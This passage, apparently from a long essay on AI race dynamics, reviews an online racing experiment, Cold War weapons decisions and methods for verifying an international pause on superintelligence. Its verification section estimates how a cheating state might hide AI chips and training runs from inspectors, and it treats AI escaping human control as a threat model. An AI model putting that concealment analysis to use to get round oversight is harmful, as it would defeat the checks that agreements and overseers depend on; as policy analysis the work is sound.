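People don't always behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an experiment in which pairs of strangers raced each other online for money. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points.

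Choosing unsafe development raised a player's own chance of a setback, which wiped out their earnings if they won or tied. For a player who always chose it, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60. They found practically no difference. They had also predicted that people who liked risk in a separate gambling task would choose unsafe development more often, and that didn't happen either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, were somewhat less careful than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, but the statistics and the discussion agree on the direction.)

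The rival's previous choice mattered more. If the rival had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 1.9 to 3.0). For a player otherwise equally likely to choose safe or unsafe development, that means a 70 per cent chance of choosing unsafe. Players tended to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, which resembles the security dilemma. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis after the main predictions had failed, and the researchers warn against reading it as proof of cause and effect.

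The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, players who were behind took more risks, and each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of turning unsafe by about a quarter. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those in front slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that players who are behind take risks to catch up, but not enough to conclude that falling behind drives unsafe development in general.

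The design also differs from a race to superintelligence in two important ways. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so nobody could ruin their rival. Players could always see each other's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival they can observe but doesn't test how they respond to doubt. One of the two authors received a grant for the work from the Future of Life Institute.

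### A danger line that nobody can locate

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of doubt about nature, rather than about a rival, in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). Players could each give up some money to keep their group from crossing a threshold into catastrophe. When everyone knew where the threshold was, groups usually cooperated enough to avoid it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold lay.

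An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions by 15 units at a cost of 10, and each loses 50 if the total cut is too small. If they know that 150 units are enough, and the other nine have made their cuts, the tenth country can prevent the catastrophe by making its own. It pays 10 to avoid losing 50. Its incentive is the same if the loss could be anything from 25 to 75 but is 50 on average.

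Now suppose the total cut needed to avert catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Once the other nine countries have cut 135, the tenth country's 15 units lower the chance of catastrophe by only 15 percentage points. Its cut saves it 7.5 on average but costs it 10, so it refuses. The others can reason the same way. Uncertainty has therefore turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by refusing even though all ten would be better off if everyone made the cut.

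A race to superintelligence may involve two kinds of uncertainty with opposite effects. When luck helps decide the winner, states have less reason to take risks, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. Doubt about the threshold at which a system would escape human control makes them less careful, since one country's restraint no longer guarantees safety. If states knew that threshold, each would have a strong reason to stop just short of it. But if it could lie anywhere within a wide range, each further advance adds only a little risk, and a state afraid of losing may decide each time that one more is worth it.

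## What states did when they had to guess about a rival

Governments have often had to guess what a rival was building, and historians can now check some of those guesses against the rival's own records. Four American cases are especially well documented. In two, the United States raced against a threat much smaller than it feared. In the other two, the rival was pressing ahead, and the United States raced in one and held back in the other.

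### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs. He had little evidence about German intentions. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

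In 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb was feasible. They said they had no information that anyone else had thought of it, but the underlying physics was public, so Germany might already be working on one. The only defence they could see was the threat to retaliate with the same weapon.

The fear was reasonable at the time. The historian Mark Walker has argued that the German and American projects were at about the same stage until the winter of 1941–42. The German army then concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research, which stayed small. A few months later, the United States set up the Manhattan Project, its enormous effort to build the bomb.

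In November 1944, the Alsos mission, an American team of soldiers and scientists following the Allied armies through Europe, found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. The Germans had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had done in Chicago two years earlier.

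Work on the American bomb continued anyway. Goudsmit later recalled telling an officer that it was wonderful they wouldn't have to use their own bomb now. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project because he thought only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using a bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up. When he asked his colleagues why they were staying, the most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity.

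*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) says that almost no scientist challenged the development of the bomb before Germany's defeat. By then the project had gained its own momentum, and its scientists were already recommending more powerful weapons for after the war. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that a "false fear" of Hitler's plans had spurred Roosevelt's decision.

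The project cost about $2 billion, and its bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody in Washington thought Japan was close to having a bomb. Many people believed the bombs would save lives by ending the war, so they wouldn't count all of the spending and deaths as harm caused by being wrong about Germany. But if doubt about Germany had been the only reason to build the bomb, the project should have ended once the papers were found in Strasbourg.

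### The hydrogen bomb

American officials soon made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The test surprised almost everyone in the US government, and the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The physicist Herbert York points out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that most American atomic scientists had done better. In 1945 they had expected the Soviets to need four or five years, and the gap between the two countries' first tests was four years and six weeks.

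Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb would ignite fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. The agency in charge of American nuclear weapons asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), whether to begin an all-out effort. None of the eight members present, including the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was in favour.

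They gave the project a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. They also recommended more research on ordinary atomic bombs, including using small fusion reactions to make them more efficient. But they objected to a weapon with no upper limit on its power, which could hardly be used without killing vast numbers of civilians.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the United States should never build it. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviets would produce one within a decade, but their case didn't depend on that. They argued that if the Soviets did build one and use it, America's large stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in reply. If they were right, the loss from holding back if a rival goes ahead (b in the earlier formula) was close to zero, so the United States could hold back without knowing what the Soviets would do.

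The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting every nation to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought it very likely that the United States could detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. The committee had explained that only a full test could show whether a design worked, so a country that cheated would have to set off a detectable explosion before it could rely on its weapon. American monitoring had just detected the first Soviet atomic test without inspectors.

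This proposal would have left some uncertainty about Soviet intentions but made it much less dangerous. The Soviets could have done years of theoretical work in secret, but proving a weapon would have given the Americans some warning.

### The case for going ahead

The commissioners who received this advice split three to two against building the bomb. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), a memorandum to President Truman, all five agreed that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans, and that the United States could probably detect the first Soviet test. They disagreed about what these judgments implied for the American decision.

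Henry Smyth, who opposed the bomb, argued that a decision not to build it would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. He wanted an early review if new talks on international control failed. Gordon Dean thought a public renunciation would give the Soviets a potential monopoly, so he preferred to approach them in secret first and build the bomb if they refused to negotiate.

Lewis Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) made the strongest case for building the hydrogen bomb. Strauss thought the weapon might take only about two years to perfect, so a Soviet project that had started earlier could be nearly finished. He had no evidence of such a project, only that the Soviets knew the principle and had the technical ability. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back for moral reasons or believe an American promise to do so. He added that if the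 United States held back and then decided to build the weapon in a crisis, the Soviets might take that as a sign of hostile intent. Reversing a pause could therefore be more dangerous than Smyth suggested.

One uncertainty about the weapon itself shrank during the debate. On 9 November, the commissioners warned that radioactivity from perhaps ten of these bombs might dangerously pollute the Earth's atmosphere. Just over two weeks later, Strauss reported that new studies put the number in the many hundreds. He wanted the bomb, so he had a reason to welcome that answer. Still, the new estimate shows how quickly research can sometimes change what people know about a shared danger, though nobody learned anything comparable about Soviet intentions in those two weeks.

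Truman decided on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. According to an account Bundy cites, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. His question didn't cover whether the Soviets would build the weapon, or whether it would matter if they got it first. On those points he had the view of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that sole Soviet possession would be "intolerable" and that American restraint wouldn't prevent it.

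Bundy found no sign that anyone in government had studied Fermi and Rabi's proposal or asked them to explain it further. He thought Truman chose correctly between the options he had, but that Truman's advisers should also have offered him a test ban. Bundy didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

### What the Soviets were doing

The Soviets were already working on a hydrogen bomb. In *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*, German Goncharov (1997), a physicist at the main Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, describes Soviet documents showing that the Soviet Union began receiving intelligence about the American research in 1945. A small group under Yakov Zel'dovich started theoretical work in June 1946, more than three years before the American debate.

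The Soviet hydrogen bomb project was already under way before Truman's order, but its pace increased in 1950. Within four days of the order, a Soviet committee met to discuss how to advance the project, as Goncharov (1996) reports in *Thermonuclear Milestones*. On 26 February the Soviet government ordered work on two designs. The timing suggests that Truman's announcement had some effect, though the Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) attributes the high-priority programme to the success of the Soviet atomic test the previous August.

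Andrei Sakharov, who led much of the Soviet design work, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead in both cases. Sakharov later became a dissident and had no reason to flatter Stalin. But he was judging how leaders would have responded to an offer they never received, and his view applies better to a unilateral American pause than to a pledge that could be verified by detecting tests.

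The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, with a yield of about ten megatons. The Soviets tested their "Layer Cake" design the following August. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it yielded 400 kilotons, about a twenty-fifth as much. In November 1955 they tested their first two-stage bomb, the kind that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful. The advocates of the American bomb were right that the Soviets would build one, but the Soviets had not nearly finished one in 1949, though Strauss had feared they might have.

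They were probably wrong about the danger of coming second. Bundy reports York's conclusion that the United States could have waited until the Soviet test of 1953 and still had plenty of time to develop an equivalent weapon. A crude calculation supports this. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's order to their first large test. If they had started in August 1953 and taken as long, they would have tested in May 1956, about six months after the first Soviet two-stage bomb. They also had more than 1,000 atomic bombs in 1953, roughly ten times as many as the Soviets, so being six months behind would hardly have left them defenceless.

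Bundy accepted York's technical argument but not its politics. A president who had renounced the bomb and then had to announce a Soviet one would have suffered severe political damage at home, even if the country was no less safe. That gives a leader a reason to race that doesn't appear in the national payoffs. It is also difficult to say what was lost through the decision, because nobody knows whether a test ban would have worked.

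### The missile gap

In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. American analysts expected the Soviets to build many such missiles. They knew the Soviets had tested one, and they could estimate what Soviet factories might produce. But the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the country, so the analysts didn't know how many missiles the Soviets were deploying.

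The official estimates fell as the photographs improved:

| When the estimate was made | Soviet intercontinental missiles expected |
|---|---|
| Late 1957 and 1958 | 500 by about 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 already in place |
| September 1961 | 10–25 already in place |

Even the last estimate was too high, since historians generally count only about four launchers at the main operational base. Much like Truman's advisers, the analysts inferred what the Soviets probably would do from what they could do. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest figures, and the Air Force wanted more missiles of its own. Rendall and colleagues note that groups with privileged information and an interest in competition have exaggerated foreign threats. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, lent support to the high estimates by boasting that his factories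 were turning out missiles like sausages.

Satellites settled the question. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. A year later, analysts had seen enough of the likely missile sites to conclude that a large hidden force was very unlikely. Anyone who said in 1957 that the number of Soviet missiles was unknowable would have been right only about the instruments available at the time.

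President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap and resisted demands for a crash programme, partly because U-2 flights had found no sign of mass Soviet deployment. He couldn't explain this publicly without revealing what the plane could see. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won. Within weeks of taking office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviets' favour. The administration still accelerated its missile programmes, and eventually settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 656 Polaris missiles in submarines.

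Most of the Minuteman missiles entered service after the satellites had exposed the error. The political scientist Desmond Ball found that the number depended heavily on bargaining with the Air Force and Congress. McNamara said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States wouldn't have needed to build such a large arsenal. As with the German bomb, learning that the threat was small didn't undo the decisions people had already made out of fear.

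The better information also created a danger. In October 1961, the Kennedy administration announced publicly that the United States was far ahead, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts as a bluff. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the next year partly to make up for this weakness. The Soviets also began a huge build-up, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans. Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, showed in 1974 that official forecasts had repeatedly underestimated this build-up. The analysts missed hundreds of missiles, after earlier overestimating the Soviet force by a similar margin.

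### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. His government suspected that the Soviets had a programme but knew very little about it.

When Nixon gave up germ weapons, the United States didn't think it needed to know whether its rival would hold back too. Jonathan Tucker, who wrote a history of the decision, describes how officials came to see the weapons as slow, unpredictable and of little added value to a nuclear arsenal that already deterred attack. The weapons were also fairly cheap, so by developing them the United States might show poorer enemies how to threaten it. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against America, he would reply with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's group had made a very similar argument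 about the hydrogen bomb. If a state loses little by holding back even when its rival goes ahead, it can do so without trusting the rival.

The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention with the Soviet Union, Britain and many other countries. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it allows work on defence and doesn't provide for inspections.

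The Soviet leadership approved a vast secret expansion of its own programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the most detailed history of the programme, describe a network of institutes that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The institutes worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that its factories were ready to produce hundreds of tonnes of anthrax if war came.

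Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used double agents to persuade the Soviets that the United States still had a secret germ weapons programme, apparently to make them waste money. If the deception worked, it would have made the United States appear to be breaking a promise it was keeping, and so given the Soviets a reason to break theirs. Nobody has shown how much it influenced Soviet officials, who had other reasons to want the weapons.

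### What the betrayal cost

The United States lost little by being deceived. The Soviets never used the weapons against it, and the programme gave them no visible advantage in the Cold War. Most of the people the programme is known to have killed were Soviet citizens. At least 66 people died in April 1979 when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk.

Even if Nixon had known in 1969 exactly what the Soviets would do, he would have had little reason to keep America's germ weapons, mainly because the country had nuclear weapons. A Soviet germ attack on American cities would have risked a nuclear reply whether or not the United States had germs of its own. An American stockpile also wouldn't have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. Vaccines would have helped, and the Biological Weapons Convention allowed them, so Nixon might have spent more on biological defence had he known.

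The programme gave the Soviet Union no way to dominate the country it had deceived, but the betrayal was still dangerous. In a nuclear war, the Soviets might have used the weapons on survivors. After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments worried for years about where its stocks and unemployed specialists might end up.

The time it took to discover the breach is more worrying. The expansion began in about 1973, but Western governments got their first detailed inside account only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people had therefore worked on a banned programme for about 16 years before outsiders could describe it with confidence. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

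American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant soon after the Sverdlovsk outbreak, while the Soviets blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to renounce biological weapons, considered the Soviet explanation plausible for several years. In 1992 he took a team to Sverdlovsk, which found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on a single day. Informed people could read the earlier evidence either way, so the dispute lasted until someone could visit the city and map where the victims had been.

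*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* is right that a state can hide a large breach for a long time. If the forbidden research had led within three or four years to a weapon that gave lasting control over every rival, the Soviet Union would have won long before Pasechnik defected. The United States didn't catch the breach in time, but it was safe because the research produced no such weapon and because it had another way to deter an attack.

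### From these weapons to superintelligence

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated their rivals, so they could not simply correct for a consistent bias. They overestimated Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb and the number of Soviet missiles in 1961, but they underestimated how soon the Soviets would have an atomic bomb, how many missiles they would build later in the 1960s, and how large their biological weapons programme was. Assuming the worst would have produced fairly accurate forecasts in the cases they underestimated and poor ones in the cases they overestimated. Even where that assumption was accurate, it was not always a reason to race, since a president who assumed the worst about Soviet biological weapons could still have given up America's.

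Perhaps the most useful lesson of the cases is that governments put much more effort into guessing what a rival would do than into asking what they would lose if the rival went ahead. When Oppenheimer's group and Nixon's advisers asked the second question, they concluded that holding back would be safe even if the rival didn't. York's later analysis suggests that Oppenheimer's group was probably right about the hydrogen bomb, and the history of Biopreparat suggests that Nixon's advisers were right about biological weapons.

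The answer may be very different for superintelligence. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes an AI that would let one state dominate the world from nuclear and biological weapons, which nobody expects to guarantee dominance. If such an AI has a decisive threshold, b could be enormous. Atomic bombs couldn't deter a state that had already taken control of them, and a rival that learned of the AI six months late might be unable to respond. On this view, the Cold War cases show only that a state can safely lose a race when the stakes are fairly low.

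The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but couldn't dictate to the Soviet Union, which is some evidence against the threshold. York notes that in 1948 a Soviet-backed coup brought communists to power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviets blockaded Berlin. However, the United States had few bombs for most of that time, and it chose not to threaten war to stop the Soviets from building their own. A superintelligent system might offer its owner quicker and less bloody ways to stay ahead. Mateusz doubts this, pointing out that the United States failed to impose its will on Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far stronger. The Cold War cases are more relevant to superintelligence to the extent that this doubt is justified.

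The four cases are much weaker evidence about how states behave when they risk ruin, because in none of them did the danger come from winning the race. A hydrogen bomb endangered everyone only if someone used it, and leaders could decide not to, whereas loss of control could follow from merely building and running an AI.

The four cases are also not a representative sample. The United States did the guessing in all of them, and they are well known partly because they make good stories. Other cases might leave a different impression. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than Western governments had thought. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had. Any list of cases also leaves out breaches that nobody has discovered.

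There is even less evidence for the claim that breaches need not be decisive. Of the four cases, only the Soviet germ programme broke a promise, since Stalin never promised not to build a hydrogen bomb and nobody had agreed to limit missiles. Even if half of all such breaches were decisive, a single case would have an even chance of being one that wasn't.

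## Verification and conditional restraint

The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for so long partly because it could operate inside ordinary-looking institutes. A secret project to build superintelligence would probably need thousands of specialised chips, a large power supply and cooling equipment. How much a state can learn about a rival's project from these traces depends mainly on how small the project can be.

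### Chips, buildings and power

The main reason to monitor computing power, usually called compute, is that the most advanced AI systems can't do without it (United Nations, *Verification of Frontier AI*, 2025). Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a processor that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that very few firms can make such chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site.

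Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and watching declared sites are feasible today. If inspectors at a declared site can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power. Undeclared chips that a state already owned when the agreement began are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house them for only 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough to fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

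A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are conspicuous beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all those below. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find depends on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

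Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines and cold stores. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a hundred-chip site.

These figures are for sites nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out that a state is hiding sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. There has been little research on evasion. Teague (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect a data centre on the seabed.

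Finding a building also doesn't show what happens inside it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it.

### People who talk

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, lists people who would know about a secret data centre, including researchers, operators, hardware sellers and cooling technicians. It proposes interviews, whistleblower protections, and sting operations against people who trade in unmonitored chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that whistleblowers could expose even a project split among many small sites.

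The Soviet germ programme is a discouraging precedent for relying on insiders to reveal secret work. If it employed an average of 30,000 people over the 16 years before Pasechnik defected, it produced one detailed inside account per 480,000 person-years. At the same rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing one each year.

The rate for AI may be much higher. Many AI researchers have worked abroad, and their former colleagues would notice if they stopped publishing. If one person in 10,000 talked each year, the same project's annual chance of exposure would be nearly 10 per cent. Nobody has measured this rate for AI, and a government that kept its researchers in a closed city could lower it.

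### Smaller means slower

Hiding a project in a small site also slows it down. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs (the computations that create an AI model) of more than 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The table shows roughly how long a hidden site would take to reach each limit, assuming an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

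| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Stricter compute limits leave a wider safety margin but are much harder to enforce. A single site too small for satellites to recognise could not exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations in a useful time, but a container of chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ within a year. The draft treaty of 2025 has the strictest limit and would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

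Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each month of finding a site with 100,000 chips, and a 1 per cent chance of finding one with 10,000. If a cheat attempts a run of 10²⁷ operations at each site, the run at the larger site has about a 61 per cent chance of finishing undetected, and the run at the smaller site about 39 per cent. With these numbers, a cheat would do better with the larger site, even though it is easier to find, because it needs to stay hidden for a much shorter time.

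A cheat could also spread the work among many sites. The most specific published estimate of how much a rival could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the group calls its recommended course Plan A. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before an agreement and that both sides do their jobs well. China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without giving America unambiguous evidence of a breach.

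The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That many chips working together could perform 10²⁷ operations in under three weeks. The group replied that this figure doesn't account for the chance of detecting the project afterwards. It also acknowledges substantial uncertainty and says many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects. A state doesn't need unambiguous evidence to act. Missing chips, a strange power bill and an unexplained resignation might each be innocent, but together they could justify an inspection.

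The nuclear record has the same weak point. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failures in verifying the main treaties that limited American and Soviet or Russian missiles. But the International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspections, which concentrated on sites that governments had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. All of the weapons programmes involved were discovered or abandoned before they produced a bomb. This gives some hope that breaches can be found in time, but the agency was looking for uranium and plutonium production, which is harder to fit in a shipping container than AI training is.

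A state can therefore learn a good deal about a rival's largest projects and much less about its small ones. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* underestimates how much a state can verify.

### Rules that are easier to check

Several proposals try to make cheating easier to detect by changing what states may do openly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping AI chips in separate data centres from other computers, because inspectors who measure a site's power use can't tell which machines are drawing it. It would also keep AI data centres off military bases, where inspections could expose unrelated secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows the practice of checking a building's design from nuclear inspections. AI inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

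*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no help from the suspected state, such as satellites, from those that need its approval, such as inspections. The first kind works even when the government is hostile, but shows only the outside of a building. Harack argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that governments can make later agreements easier by investing in verification now, but warns that detailed rules for AI in mobile weapons face severe political obstacles.

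### Capability and compute

Any limit on compute has to answer the essay author's objection that a better method might reach the decisive threshold with less of it.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and researchers make training three times as efficient each year. After three years, reaching the same capability would take one twenty-seventh of the operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could then reach the capability of a 10²⁷-operation run in about three and a half months instead of eight years. The agreement would still limit compute as intended, but it would no longer keep capability down.

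A commenter on *AI 2040* raises the same problem, arguing that researchers free to publish might discover an algorithm that makes an AI superhuman on modest hardware. Another commenter thinks a compute limit would slow such discoveries because, by the commenter's own estimate, about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. This reply is weaker if the other 10 per cent includes the discovery of such an algorithm.

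Plan A tries to slow progress in algorithms much more than growth in compute. One of its authors explains that algorithms can spread to secret projects while chips don't, so progress from extra chips is safer. Tom Davidson, who studies rapid AI progress, calls the extra chips "dry tinder" because companies could quickly use them for the forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. Another *AI 2040* commenter would instead restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve slowly, which the commenter thinks might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

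These replies don't show that compute tracks capability exactly, but an agreement needs only a limit with some margin and a way to lower it as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that each reduction makes hidden sites harder to find and gives more states the means to cheat. How long a pause could last would then depend on how fast the limit had to fall. Inspectors could also test the capabilities of models they know about.

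*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls verification "indispensable" for any slowdown, and doubts that checking totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, would be enough. A state might report the right total and use the operations for something forbidden. Rerunning part of a declared job would help catch this, but inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets.

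### A pause that ends if the rival cheats

A state doesn't have to be nearly certain that its rival will comply if it would discover a breach in time to respond. Let d be the probability that it does, and suppose that it then ends up no worse off than if it had never paused. The loss from pausing, b in the earlier formula, now arises only if the rival races and isn't caught in time. Pausing has the higher expected payoff when

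q < a / (a + (1 − d)b)

where a is what the state gains by pausing if the rival pauses too. The table gives this limit on q for the hare-and-stag payoffs, where b is 3 times a, and for a much more frightened state whose b is 99 times a.

| Chance of catching a breach in time | b = 3a | b = 99a |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 1% |
| 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 90% | 77% | 9% |
| 99% | 97% | 50% |

If detection is poor, the frightened state can pause only when q, the probability that its rival cheats, is very close to zero. Detection that works half the time helps little, but if 99 breaches in 100 are caught, even this state can pause with a rival that is as likely to cheat as not. A high detection rate, d, should also lower q, because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.

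Under a pause that lapses after a breach, the state no longer needs a precise estimate of its rival's intentions, but it does need to know how soon it would discover a breach and how long the rival would then take to win. The rival's time to win may be as hard to estimate as q. If a breakthrough could take the rival to the threshold in a month, yearly inspections would probably detect the breach too late.

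False alarms could also end such a pause. Suppose both states comply, but each month there is a 2 per cent chance that something harmless looks like a breach. If any alarm ends the agreement, it has only about a 48 per cent chance of lasting three years. The states could instead respond to an alarm with an inspection, which would make the agreement last longer but give a real cheat more time.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that monitoring may reveal a breach but doesn't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders, technology and relative power change. The states would also have to trust the inspectors and their equipment, and trust each other not to use inspections for spying. This is a good objection to calling such a system "trustless". A state can still accept an agreement that may collapse, as long as it can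 see the collapse coming and isn't defenceless when it happens.

### Staying ready to resume

A state can lose less if an agreement collapses by keeping its research team together and its chips in working order. Suppose a cheating rival needs 12 months to reach the threshold, and inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of detecting the cheating each month. A state that needs six months' warning to catch up has only a 26 per cent chance of finding out in time. If it can catch up in one month, the chance rises to 43 per cent.

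But the rival is probably keeping its own chips ready too. If that lets it reach the threshold in six months instead of 12, the state's chance of finding out in time falls to 23 per cent, slightly lower than before either side prepared. Idle chips also create the danger that Davidson describes. It would be safer for a state to keep the abilities that help it catch up after a rival's breach without helping it commit its own, but the same researchers and chips generally do both.

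Plan A would place each state's newest computers within its rival's reach if the agreement failed, so a state that broke the agreement would risk the advantage it hoped to gain. Readiness then depends on more than how quickly each side notices a breach. Each side must also be willing to leave valuable equipment vulnerable and believe that its rival won't attack without cause.

### Deterrence by sabotage

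In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The sabotage could start with a covert cyberattack and escalate, if necessary, to a strike on a data centre. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argued that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

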